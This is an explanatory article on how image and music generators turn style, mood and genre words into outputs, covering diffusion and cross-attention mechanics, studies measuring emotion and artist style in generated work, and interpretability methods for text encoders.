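# How Image and Music Generators Interpret Style, Mood and Genre

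## How a prompt becomes a picture or a piece of music

Text-to-image and text-to-music generators are neural networks that turn a short written request, the prompt, into a picture or a recording. A prompt can name things a person could point at, such as a cow or a trumpet, or a style, mood or genre, such as "Rembrandt", "sad" or "jazz". The generators often produce something recognisable for these abstract concepts, although no engineer wrote a rule linking Rembrandt to dark backgrounds or sadness to slow tempos. During training, a network adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs resemble the captioned pictures or recordings in its training data. The link between a word and a look or sound lies in those weights. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for examining image generators, describes the mechanisms inside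 them as still poorly understood.

Any explanation of a single result has to start from the path a word takes through the network.

### From "A cow with Rembrandt style" to pixels

In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) gave this prompt to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a well-established open image generator. SDXL is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps (30 in their experiment). It uses three networks to generate an image.

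First, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). Generators of this design typically take their encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Each token's vector also depends on the words before it, so in "Rembrandt style", the vector for "style" can include information about "Rembrandt".

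The denoising network then works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers much smaller than the picture itself. To train it, researchers compress a real picture into a latent $h_0$ and mix in random noise $\varepsilon$, which gives $h_t = \alpha_t h_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise at step $t$. They then adjust the network until it can predict $\varepsilon$ from $h_t$ and the caption. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampling procedure removes part of the prediction, and the process repeats until the latent represents a picture.

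Diffusion generators usually exaggerate the prompt's effect along the way, a trick called classifier-free guidance. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, give the formula, which is the same for pictures and music:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\varepsilon_{c} - \varepsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the noise prediction with the prompt, $\varepsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is a number above 1 that the user or developer sets. A larger $w$ makes the output follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. A high $w$ may therefore be part of the reason a picture looks overwhelmingly like Rembrandt, and anyone explaining the resemblance should check the setting before attributing it to the word in the prompt.

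The denoising network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in vectors, computes on them and passes new vectors on, and the vectors it produces while the model runs are its activations. In SDXL the stack is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention, an operation by which each position in the picture draws information from the prompt's tokens. In the notation of Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*:

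$$\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, c) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V W_O, \qquad Q = hW_Q,\quad K = cW_K,\quad V = cW_V$$

Here $h$ holds the activations from the layer below, with one row per position in the picture, and $c$ holds the prompt's embeddings, with one row per token. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weights fixed in training. $W_Q$ turns each position into a query (a row of $Q$), while $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token into a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). Multiplying $Q$ by $K^T$, which is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged, gives a score for each pair of position and token. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then converts each position's scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which add up to 1. The layer uses these weights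 to average the tokens' values, applies $W_O$ to map the average back to the size of $h$, and adds the result to $h$.

If only three tokens matter for a patch of canvas beside the cow, with scores of 2 for "Rembrandt", 1 for "cow" and 0 for "with", the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of what the patch receives is then the value vector of "Rembrandt". The formula doesn't show how that vector affects colour or brushwork.

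Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. At the same position, one head may put most of its weight on "Rembrandt" and another on "cow". $K$ and $V$ depend only on the prompt, so they stay the same through all 30 steps, while $Q$ changes with the emerging picture.

Finally, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. It receives no text, so the prompt influences only the earlier steps.

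### "Sad, slow jazz", two ways

Modrzejewski and colleagues sort most music generators into two families, one of which applies the diffusion method used for images to sound. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes a model with three parts much like SDXL's: an autoencoder that compresses the waveform and restores it, a text encoder based on the language model T5, and a diffusion transformer with about a billion weights that generates up to 47 seconds of stereo. According to *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026), the transformer has 24 layers with 24 heads each, so "sad" might matter in any of 576 heads at every denoising step.

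*ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model for whole songs that follows the same plan with more inputs. A text encoder, a lyrics encoder and an encoder for the singer's voice all feed into the denoising network through cross-attention. The latent is a compressed spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A decoder restores the spectrogram, and another network, a vocoder, turns it into a waveform. The text encoder is mT5, a multilingual language model trained only on text, and the developers kept it frozen, so it has never learned from recordings. Its vector for "sad" reflects how people write about sadness, and the rest of the system has to learn how that relates to chords and tempo.

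The same cross-attention formula applies to music, except that the rows of $h$ are now slices of time, about 10.8 per second in ACE-Step. Each slice gets its own weights over "sad", "slow" and "jazz". This works well enough for timbre, which can be present in a single slice, but tempo depends on how beats are spaced across slices. At 60 beats a minute, for example, a beat falls roughly every eleventh slice. Cross-attention handles each slice separately, so the spacing presumably depends on the self-attention layers, which combine information from different slices instead of from the prompt.

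MusicGen belongs to the other lineage. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts compressed audio one piece after another, as a chatbot predicts text. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) cut the sound into 50 frames per second and describe each frame with four audio tokens, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a coarse version of the frame, and the other three correct what it missed. Thirty seconds of music takes 6,000 tokens, which the model generates in about 1,500 steps by staggering the four streams. At each step it takes in the audio tokens so far, draws on the T5 vectors for "sad, slow jazz" through cross-attention in every layer, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program then picks at random from the 250 most likely tokens, so the same prompt gives a different piece each time.

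When a clip's mood is set means something different in each design. A diffusion model revises the whole clip at every step, so the mood may settle early or late in the denoising. MusicGen generates the music in order from beginning to end and doesn't change a token after drawing it. If the opening bars come out cheerful, the rest of the music continues from them.

Some newer systems put a language model in front of the generator. In *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), the language model expands the user's request into a fuller description and specifies the tempo in beats per minute, the key, the duration and the song's structure before a diffusion transformer renders the audio. Much of such a system's interpretation of "sad, slow jazz" may therefore be readable as text, but the diffusion transformer still has to turn that text into sound.

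### What has changed since SDXL, and what companies disclose

Much of the research on style in image generators used U-Nets, but the field has been moving away from them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes their replacement, a transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers) that puts the text tokens and image patches into one sequence. Attention is joint, meaning that the keys and values of the text ($t$) are stacked on those of the image ($v$) and every token can draw on all of them. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes this as $K = [K_t; K_v]$ and $V = [V_t; V_v]$. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) places FLUX.1, Z-Image and Qwen-Image in this group, and identifies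 a smaller set of image generators that instead predict image tokens one by one, as MusicGen does with audio tokens.

In a U-Net, information flows one way, from the prompt to the picture. Under joint attention, the text tokens also draw on the picture, so the vector for "Rembrandt" changes from layer to layer and step to step, and comes to include information about the half-finished image. This makes a word's influence harder to trace, because a large attention weight on that token is no longer a clean measure of how much came from the word.

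The text encoders have grown too. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, partly because its training had already aligned language with vision. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) also uses it, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the later Qwen3-VL and accepts prompts of up to about a thousand tokens. Such an encoder may already contain a good deal of knowledge about Rembrandt before the image network starts.

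Music generators have adopted transformers, but some of the main ones have kept cross-attention. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to feed text vectors from a frozen encoder, T5Gemma, into the transformer's 20 to 26 blocks, the number depending on the size of the model. Information therefore still flows one way, from prompt to sound. The small models use standard attention, as in the formula above, but the formula needs adapting for the medium and large ones, which use differential attention, a variant that roughly doubles the size of the query and key projections.

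All of this concerns models whose developers published the design. Much less is known about the most widely used commercial systems. OpenAI declined to specify whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions a thinking mode in which a reasoning system develops a basic prompt before the final image, which resembles the planner in ACE-Step 1.5. For the successor released in September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms. Suno and Udio, the best-known song generators, launched without technical reports, as Modrzejewski and colleagues note. Outsiders can study the output of these systems but not their internals, so findings about layers and heads come from open models,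 and it is uncertain whether they apply to closed ones.

### Why a style is harder to trace than a cow

Two people looking at a picture will rarely disagree about whether it contains a cow or where the cow is, but they can't be expected to agree in the same way about its style. Ferrara and colleagues point out that style has no universally accepted definition, and that its usual ingredients (colour, brushstrokes, composition, perspective) overlap with what the picture depicts. Computer vision has traditionally treated style and content as independent, but nothing in a diffusion model's training requires the model to do so. In the Rembrandt picture, part of the area tied to the style word was clothing on the cow.

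Genre and mood cause the same problem in music. "Jazz" refers to harmony, rhythm, a way of playing and a set of instruments, and a saxophone is part of a recording's content just as a cow is part of a painting's. "Sad" does not describe any particular second of a song. The words in a prompt also overlap. If a user asks for a song that is sad and slow, a listener cannot tell which word lowered the tempo, because a slow tempo is one of the things that makes music sound sad. Researchers call this entanglement, meaning that changing one concept also changes another. Some of it may be a defect of the model, but some surely exists because the concepts themselves overlap.

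Researchers often describe emotion on two scales instead of with a list of mood words. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Sadness is low on both, anger is unpleasant but excited, and contentment is pleasant but calm. The most common test of mood, which Staniszewski and colleagues use, compares "happy" with "sad", but happy music tends to be both livelier and more pleasant than sad music. A model could therefore do well on this test by changing only the energy of a piece, even if it couldn't control how pleasant the music sounds.

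### Scores and tools

Because a quality like sadness can't be pinpointed in a song, studies commonly score the whole output against a text. In the standard scores, one encoder turns the picture or recording into a vector, another does the same for a text such as "sad music", and the score is the similarity of the two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP provides these encoders for images, and CLAP provides them for audio of all kinds. MuQ is a music encoder that comes with a matching text encoder.

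Even a good match gets a CLIP or CLAP score far below 1. Copet and colleagues report a CLAP score of 0.31 for their largest text-only model and 0.19 for Riffusion, an older system. Prakash and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.32 for an ordinary image of Jack Sparrow, which dropped to 0.25 after the edit that was best at giving him spectacles. Some generators also use CLIP or CLAP to encode the prompt. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that when the same network supplies the score, the system and its metric can miss the same things.

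Researchers mainly use four tools to look inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a known concept from the model's activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which ones carry a concept. The two runs typically use prompts that differ only in that concept (a counterfactual prompt pair). Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning.

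### Three answers to "how did it do that?"

Suppose the prompt "sad, slow jazz" produces a piano trio in a minor key at 65 beats a minute. One way to explain how the model made it sad is to describe the output. The piece has a minor key and a low tempo, and versions generated without the word "sad" do not. Researchers can establish this by measurement for any system, including closed ones.

Another answer locates the concept within the model. For example, if swapping in activations from a "happy" run at two particular layers brightens the song, while the same swap at other layers does little, that is evidence that the model carries the concept in those two layers. This test requires access to the model's activations.

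The most demanding answer would explain how those layers process the word "sad" and how later layers turn the result, step by step, into a slower tempo and a flattened third. It would also have to predict what happens when someone alters one of the steps.

These are easy to confuse. For example, a heatmap for the word "Rembrandt" that highlights the background of a painting only shows a location. It would look the same whether the word darkened the paint there or added a curtain.

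## Measuring whether the output shows the requested style, mood or genre

Before asking which layer made a song sad, a researcher needs evidence that the word "sad" changed the song at all. One gloomy clip isn't enough, because some generators may produce melancholy piano music for half the prompts they receive. To measure the word's effect, the researcher generates some outputs with the word and others without it (or with a different word), keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The researcher repeats this with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the starting noise or the random draws, and has people or software judge the results.

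### Prompts and seeds

When a prompt is a single emotion word, any mood in the output must come from that word or from the model's defaults. Few users write such prompts, though. In *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations*, Alvarado (2025) added one subject to each emotion word, producing prompts like "scared tree". In *EmoGenie*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided prompts that contain only an emotion word. One of their prompts describes a teenage passenger with an annoyed expression and a slightly tightened jaw.

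Natural prompts like that are useful for comparing products but poor for finding out how a model interprets a particular word. If the prompt includes both "annoyed" and a tight jaw, a tight jaw in the picture doesn't show what the model does with "annoyed". Some of Xing and colleagues' prompts for fear and anger, such as one for a long dark corridor, don't name the emotion.

The number of seeds determines how precisely a study can measure the outputs from one prompt. Suppose clips from the same prompt vary in pleasantness with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The average of $n$ clips then has a standard error of $1.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.6 points for four clips and about 0.3 for fourteen. Alvarado generated four images per prompt, while Xing and colleagues generated one. One image per prompt is enough for averages over hundreds of prompts, but it can't show whether a particular failure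 was typical for its prompt.

### What listeners heard in AImoclips

The most direct test of mood words in music comes from Go, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AImoclips*. They chose twelve words, three for each combination of high and low valence and arousal:

- happy, excited, energetic (pleasant and lively)
- angry, anxious, scared (unpleasant and lively)
- sad, gloomy, dull (unpleasant and calm)
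- relaxed, calm, tranquil (pleasant and calm)

Each word had to appear in a published dictionary of English words that people had rated from 1 to 9 for valence and arousal. The researchers dropped any word with a rating between 4 and 6 on either scale and used the remaining words' ratings as targets for the music.

The researchers tested four open systems (AudioLDM 2, MusicGen, Mustango and Stable Audio Open) and two commercial ones (Suno v4.5 and Udio v1.5 Allegro). They prompted the open systems with each word followed by "instrumental", and Suno and Udio with the word alone and their instrumental option switched on. Each system produced 14 clips per word, 1,008 in all, and the researchers took a random ten-second excerpt from each clip, avoiding the beginning and end.

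The 111 listeners, all fluent Korean speakers, rated in Korean how pleasant and how aroused the clips sounded, again from 1 to 9. Go and colleagues removed 17 clips with three or fewer ratings, which left 991 clips with four to nine ratings each.

An example with invented numbers shows how to read such data. Suppose the dictionary gives "gloomy" a valence of 2.8 and one system's gloomy clips average 4.1. The deviation is

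$$4.1 - 2.8 = +1.3$$

The word is 2.2 points below the neutral midpoint of 5, but the clips are only 0.9 below it, so they have lost about 59% of the intended unpleasantness. Suppose also that "happy" has a target of 8.2 and the happy clips average 6.9, a deviation of −1.3. The two deviations, +1.3 and −1.3, average zero, which looks like perfect accuracy even though both sets of clips drifted towards neutral.

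A second system might produce clips that all sound 0.8 points more pleasant than the first system's, scoring 4.9 for "gloomy" and 7.7 for "happy". Its average deviation of +0.8 shows a bias towards pleasantness. It drifts towards neutral as much as the first system does, because in both cases the happy clips score only 2.8 points above the gloomy ones, while the words themselves are 5.4 points apart. A study therefore has to report the average deviation and the drift towards neutral separately, which requires words from both ends of the scale.

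Go and colleagues found that clips from all six systems drifted towards neutral. Suno and Udio also sounded more pleasant than the words called for, while the four open systems sounded less pleasant. In arousal, AudioLDM 2 and Mustango were calmer than intended, and the other four were livelier.

Listeners' ratings matched the intended arousal better than the intended valence. Listeners clearly separated clips prompted with lively words from those prompted with calm ones, but their valence ratings for "sad" and "calm" music overlapped considerably. With Suno and Udio, the ratings for angry, anxious and scared clips covered most of the same range as those for happy, excited and energetic clips. A user who asks these systems for angry music may well get something energetic and rather enjoyable.

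Go and colleagues suggest that the commercial systems sound more pleasant because listeners prefer their output and because they have higher sample rates. Sample rate is a weak explanation, since Stable Audio Open has the same rate as Suno and Udio (44.1 kHz) but falls in the less pleasant group. Preference is a better one. *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025) tested AI-generated music on listeners and found a strong correlation between ratings of valence and liking. If people rate music they like as more pleasant, part of Suno's bias comes from listeners' preference for its output, not from how it processes the word "gloomy".

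The drift towards neutral is also hard to interpret. The targets are ratings of words, and listeners might not rate even a skilled composer's gloomy piece as unpleasant as the word "gloomy". Averaging also pulls scores towards neutral, because a clip that two listeners rate 2 and two others rate 8 gets a 5. Go and colleagues didn't include human-made music in the comparison, so they can't tell how much of the drift comes from the generators.

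Human-made music does help with the gap between valence and arousal. Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Emotion Bias in Music Emotion Recognition and Generation*, measured how far apart groups of real recordings lie in the embeddings of several audio encoders. They used the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread) of two sets of embeddings:

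$$F = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_a \Sigma_b}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Groups that differed only in valence were 8.7 and 10.5 apart, while groups that differed only in arousal were 16.6 and 23.1 apart. Arousal is more audible than valence in music, whoever made it, which may partly explain the generators' better results on arousal.

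### A classifier as the judge

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers use a trained classifier instead. Heydari (2026) did this in *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?*, starting with 1,000 existing tracks from ten genres. The classifier, Music2Emotion, estimated each track's valence and arousal and assigned emotion tags. Another model wrote a description of the track, and GPT-4 merged the description with the top three tags into a prompt. Three systems each generated a 30-second clip from every prompt. Heydari also tested MusicGen and InspireMusic with the original audio and no text. Music2Emotion then rated all the generated clips, and Heydari compared these ratings with those of the source tracks.

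| Configuration | Valence error | Arousal error | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, text | 0.744 | 0.983 | 0.519 | 0.666 |
| InspireMusic, text | 0.825 | 0.953 | 0.441 | 0.613 |
| Stable Audio Open, text | 0.821 | 1.384 | 0.465 | 0.659 |
| MusicGen, audio | 0.966 | 1.416 | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| InspireMusic, audio | 1.223 | 1.563 | 0.031 | −0.017 |

The errors are average absolute differences between the source track and the new clip. They are smaller for valence in every row, and Heydari concludes that the systems preserve valence more reliably than arousal. But the correlations favour arousal in all three text configurations. (Heydari's caption for a plot of the same data claims stronger correlations for valence, which the numbers contradict.)

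Both results can be true because the two metrics measure different things. A correlation shows whether livelier source tracks lead to livelier clips, and it ignores any constant shift or shrinkage. An absolute error counts both. The relationship is easiest to see with squared errors. If $x$ is the value for the source and $y$ the value for the clip, with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and correlation $r$, then

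$$\text{mean squared error} = (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x - \sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_x\sigma_y(1 - r)$$

If the source tracks hardly differ in valence, $\sigma_x$ is small, and a system can achieve a low error by giving every clip the same average valence, without preserving any of the differences between tracks. Conversely, Stable Audio Open's arousal correlation nearly matches MusicGen's, so it ranks the tracks about as well, but its arousal error is 40% larger. Its clips are probably too lively or too calm overall, or vary in arousal by the wrong amount.

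The classifier also affects the comparison. *Dissonance Spectrum explicitly models perceptual frequency interactions for better music understanding* (2026) reports that a baseline version of Music2Emo, apparently the same model, explains 72% of the variance in people's arousal ratings and 57% in their valence ratings. Music emotion models are often weaker on valence. According to *Concordance-Optimal Continuous Music Emotion Estimation* (2026), a meta-analysis found that the best published models reach correlations with human ratings of about 0.81 for arousal and 0.67 for valence.

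A classifier that can't predict valence well tends to give values near the average. If it is well calibrated and explains 57% of the variance, its predictions spread only about 75% as widely as the human ratings ($\sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.75$), compared with 85% for arousal. This narrower spread lowers the valence errors, while the classifier's mistakes, which differ from clip to clip, lower the valence correlations. Together, these could produce the pattern in Heydari's table even if the generators handled valence and arousal equally well.

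There is little evidence that generators convey valence better than arousal. Go and colleagues also measured absolute deviations, but used human listeners and strongly emotional words, and found that generators conveyed arousal better than valence.

### When one classifier sets the target and scores the result

Heydari acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that Music2Emotion both supplies the target and scores the output. If the classifier wrongly associates loud, bright guitars with happiness, it will tag a furious source track with that sound as happy. The generator, prompted for happy music with bright guitars, then produces more loud guitars, and the classifier rates the new clip as happy too. The system gets a good score, although a person would hear anger in the source and perhaps in the clip as well.

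In symbols, the classifier reports $v + b$, where $v$ is the valence people would hear and $b$ is its own error. The difference between source and clip is then

$$(v_s + b_s) - (v_g + b_g) = (v_s - v_g) + (b_s - b_g)$$

If the classifier makes the same error on both, $b_s - b_g$ is zero and the error does not affect the score. The score then measures only consistency according to that one classifier.

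The circularity may also have helped the text configurations. Text beat audio on 67% of tracks for InspireMusic, which uses the same model for both. Heydari suggests that explicit emotion labels are easier for a generator to follow than a recording. That may be right, but the text prompts also contained the judge's own tags, which the audio runs lacked. Every text prompt combined the tags with a musical description, and there were no text runs without the tags, so the experiment can't show how much the emotion words contributed.

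Scoring with a second classifier would help, provided it learned from different labels and uses a different audio encoder. When Li and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on different encoders' embeddings of the same recordings, it explained between 10% and 59% of the variance in valence, depending on the encoder. They recommend averaging Fréchet distances over several encoders. This reduces dependence on any one encoder, but it compares sets of recordings and can't rate a single clip. A sample of human ratings is still the best check on whether the automatic scores match what people hear.

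### Emotion words in pictures

Software can measure some properties of a picture directly from its pixels, without a judge. Alvarado used this approach to study colour in a variant of SDXL. The first of two experiments used eight words, one for each combination of high or low valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Alvarado paired each word with 21 subjects and generated four images per pair, for a total of 672.

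On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), pleasant words made the pictures about 8 points lighter, and high-arousal words made them about 15 points darker. But Alvarado's estimates imply that pleasantness doesn't make pictures lighter when the words are calm and convey control, such as "reliable". Pleasant words also made the pictures somewhat more colourful, by 2.7 points of chroma.

However, only one word represented each combination of valence, arousal and dominance. "Soft", the word for pleasant, calm and low in dominance, also describes a kind of light, and "beastly" suggests an animal. The differences between those words are real, but attributing them to valence or arousal requires testing more words per combination. The first experiment also had no plain "tree" to compare with "scared tree", so it shows how the emotion words differ from one another but not what adding an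 emotion word does.

Light and colour are an incomplete guide to mood. *EmoScene* (2026) gives counterexamples to the rule that dark means negative, including fireworks and a candle-lit dinner. *CoEmoGen* (2025) argues that adjusting colour or style is ineffective when the content of the picture stays fixed. If a generator darkens a "sad" street scene, the darkness may do less to make it look sad than an empty bench does.

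Xing and colleagues used human raters to cover content and composition as well. They ran 800 prompts through eight generators, from PixArt-Σ (2024) to GPT-Image-2 (2026), and collected 15 ratings for each of the 6,400 images. For half the prompts, raters named the emotion that a person in the picture was expressing, and for the other half, the emotion that the picture evoked in them. An image counted as a success if the target emotion got the most votes or tied for the most.

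Every model succeeded on at least 95% of happy faces, but success rates for fearful faces ranged from 0% for Stable Diffusion 3 to 87% for GPT-Image-2. Among evoked emotions, which are those an image should make the viewer feel, contentment was the most reliable (88% to 100%) and anger was the hardest (0% to 38%). A model that depicts emotions well doesn't necessarily evoke them as well. GPT-Image-2 had the best overall score for expressed emotion, 91%, but scored 75% for evoked emotion, slightly below Qwen-Image's 77%.

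The low scores for anger may come from the prompts rather than the generators. One anger prompt asks for graffiti on a freshly painted wall, and even a perfect picture of that could leave many viewers amused or indifferent. The success rule is also lenient. The target emotion only needs more votes than any other, so four of the fifteen votes can be enough if the rest are spread out.

Xing and colleagues also compared the human ratings with those of AI models that accept images. For seven general-purpose models, the rank correlations with people were 0.65 to 0.78 for valence but only 0.23 to 0.39 for arousal. In music, by contrast, automatic judges are better at arousal. A researcher who used such judges for both media might conclude that image generators are good at valence and music generators at arousal, when the difference came from the judges. Valence and arousal are also related in human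 ratings. *Beyond traditional stimuli* reports a correlation of −0.72 between them among negative AI-generated images, meaning that more unpleasant images tended to cause more arousal.

The same caution applies to *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024), which used automatic emotion recognition and found that Stable Diffusion models over-represented fear regardless of the prompt. It found similar results for ChatGPT and Gemini. Mehta and Buntain validated their recognition methods first, but if the recogniser tends to label generated images as fearful because of how they look, it would give a similar result for every generator.

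### Scoring an artist's style

CLIP is the obvious automatic way to measure style, but it is known to put a lot of weight on what a picture shows, so it may match a generated Rembrandt-style cow with other cows rather than with Rembrandt's paintings. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built a descriptor that responds less to content, and it became the standard tool. They started from CLIP's weights and trained it on 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags, mostly taken from captions. Training pulled together the embeddings of images that shared a tag, as well as those of flipped, rotated and resized versions of the same image. The researchers left out blurring and colour changes because these alter style.

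To score a generator, one group of researchers averaged the embeddings of an artist's paintings into a prototype and measured how similar the generated images were to it. They tested 96 artists on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Images meant to imitate Georges Seurat scored high, and those meant to imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low. The researchers later learned that the developers had reportedly removed Rutkowski's work from the training data, which is good evidence that the score measures something real. After looking through the images, they hypothesized that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present.

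Human viewers can't easily replace automatic descriptors. Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 untrained people to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one, and most of the automatic descriptors did better. On a collection of works by 1,119 artists, the descriptor's closest match was by the right artist 65% of the time. It often confused painters from the same movement, such as Monet and Sisley, as a casual viewer might.

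The subject of the picture still affects the score. When the prompt named only an artist, the closest match in the training images had the right artist's name in 24.5% of cases. When the prompt asked for a dog in the artist's style, this fell to 4.9%. The generator may apply the style less well to dogs, or the descriptor may rely partly on the artist's usual subjects, which the generator tends to add when the prompt doesn't specify a subject. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

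Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether the raw score means the same thing for every artist. For artist $k$, he defines the discrimination gap as

$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the median similarity between the artist's own works, and $c_k$ is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. A negative gap means that the artist's pictures typically resemble someone else's more than one another. In a collection of 1,799 artworks by 91 artists, the gap was negative for 23 of them. Two genuine works by Delacroix have a typical similarity of 0.37, while a Delacroix and a Goya have 0.46. A generator could produce a flawless Delacroix and get a better score for imitating Goya.

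Many of these gaps are small, and only two of the 23 were clearly negative once Frochte allowed for the limited number of works per artist. Averaging over many works, as most evaluations do, reduced the count from 23 to 15, and a correction for how close each picture generally is to its nearest neighbours reduced it to four. The differences in scale between artists are a bigger practical problem. Goya's works have a median similarity of 0.78 to one another and Klimt's only 0.28, so a score of 0.45 would be poor for an imitation Goya but remarkably high for an imitation Klimt. The fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 don't work for comparisons between individual works, and Somepalli and colleagues never proposed them for that.

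For "a cow in the style of Rembrandt", a raw score for similarity to Rembrandt's paintings is hard to interpret. A more informative test would generate cows with and without his name in the prompt, using the same seeds, score every image for similarity to Rembrandt and to painters close to him, such as his pupils, and report how much the name raised each score. If the scores for his pupils rose just as much, his name may have made the images look like seventeenth-century Dutch painting in general.

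## Reading what the text encoder makes of an abstract word

Any effect that "melancholy" has on a picture begins in the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder outputs 59,136 numbers, arranged as 77 vectors of 768, and nobody can identify a mood by reading them. Some researchers therefore look for single numbers inside the encoder that respond to one concept. Others use the generator to draw what the encoder has computed partway through its computation, or express the concept as a mixture of other words.

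### Units for emotions and art styles

Each number in a layer's activations comes from one unit, also called a neuron. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined units near the end of CLIP's image encoder. For each unit, they collected the pictures that activated it most, computed an artificial image that activated it strongly, and checked which English words also activated it strongly when shown as pictures of text.

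Goh and colleagues found dozens of units for emotions. One responded both to smiles and to written words like "joy", and another responded to surprise even when most of the face was hidden. Other units responded to ways of drawing, rendering or photographing an image. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, lists three of these art-style units by number (75, 587 and 122). In a sample of 50 units, the researchers judged 76% interpretable, found that 18% mixed several meanings, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

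The unit closest to "melancholy" may be one labelled "mental illness". It responds most strongly to words like "depression" and "therapy", but its low to middle activations represent common negative emotions such as sadness. Someone who labelled it from only its strongest examples would miss these emotions, which matter for a sad picture.

All of these units are in CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion takes its prompt vectors from CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's training aligned the two encoders, so the text encoder presumably separates joy from surprise as well, though it could do so with a quite different arrangement of units. The 2021 work is good evidence that CLIP learned emotions and styles from captioned pictures, but it doesn't locate them in the text encoder.

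### Drawing a picture from an unfinished encoding

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined the text encoder itself. Normally a prompt passes through all of the encoder's layers and a final normalisation, which rescales the vectors, before it reaches the generator. The Diffusion Lens stops at an earlier layer $l$, applies the same normalisation and generates an image from the result:

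$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\left(\mathrm{LN}(h^{l})\right)$$

Here $h^l$ holds the vectors after layer $l$, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the whole diffusion process. The method needs no retraining and produces a series of pictures that show how the encoding develops.

Toker and colleagues applied the method to every fourth layer of two text encoders, the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the T5 encoder in the image generator Deep Floyd. They used four seeds per prompt. Human annotators and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images, such as whether a given object appeared in the right colour. The main results come from T5 and cover only prompts that succeeded at the final layer.

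Single objects became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, while "a pink snail and an orange donut" came out right only at layer 24. Earlier layers often produced the right elements but not the right relations between them. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 gave clouds as frosting.

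Common animals also appeared earlier, some by layer 8, while uncommon ones mostly appeared near the top layer. T5's images tended to show first an animal, then a mammal, then the particular species, whereas CLIP's first meaningful image already resembled the final animal.

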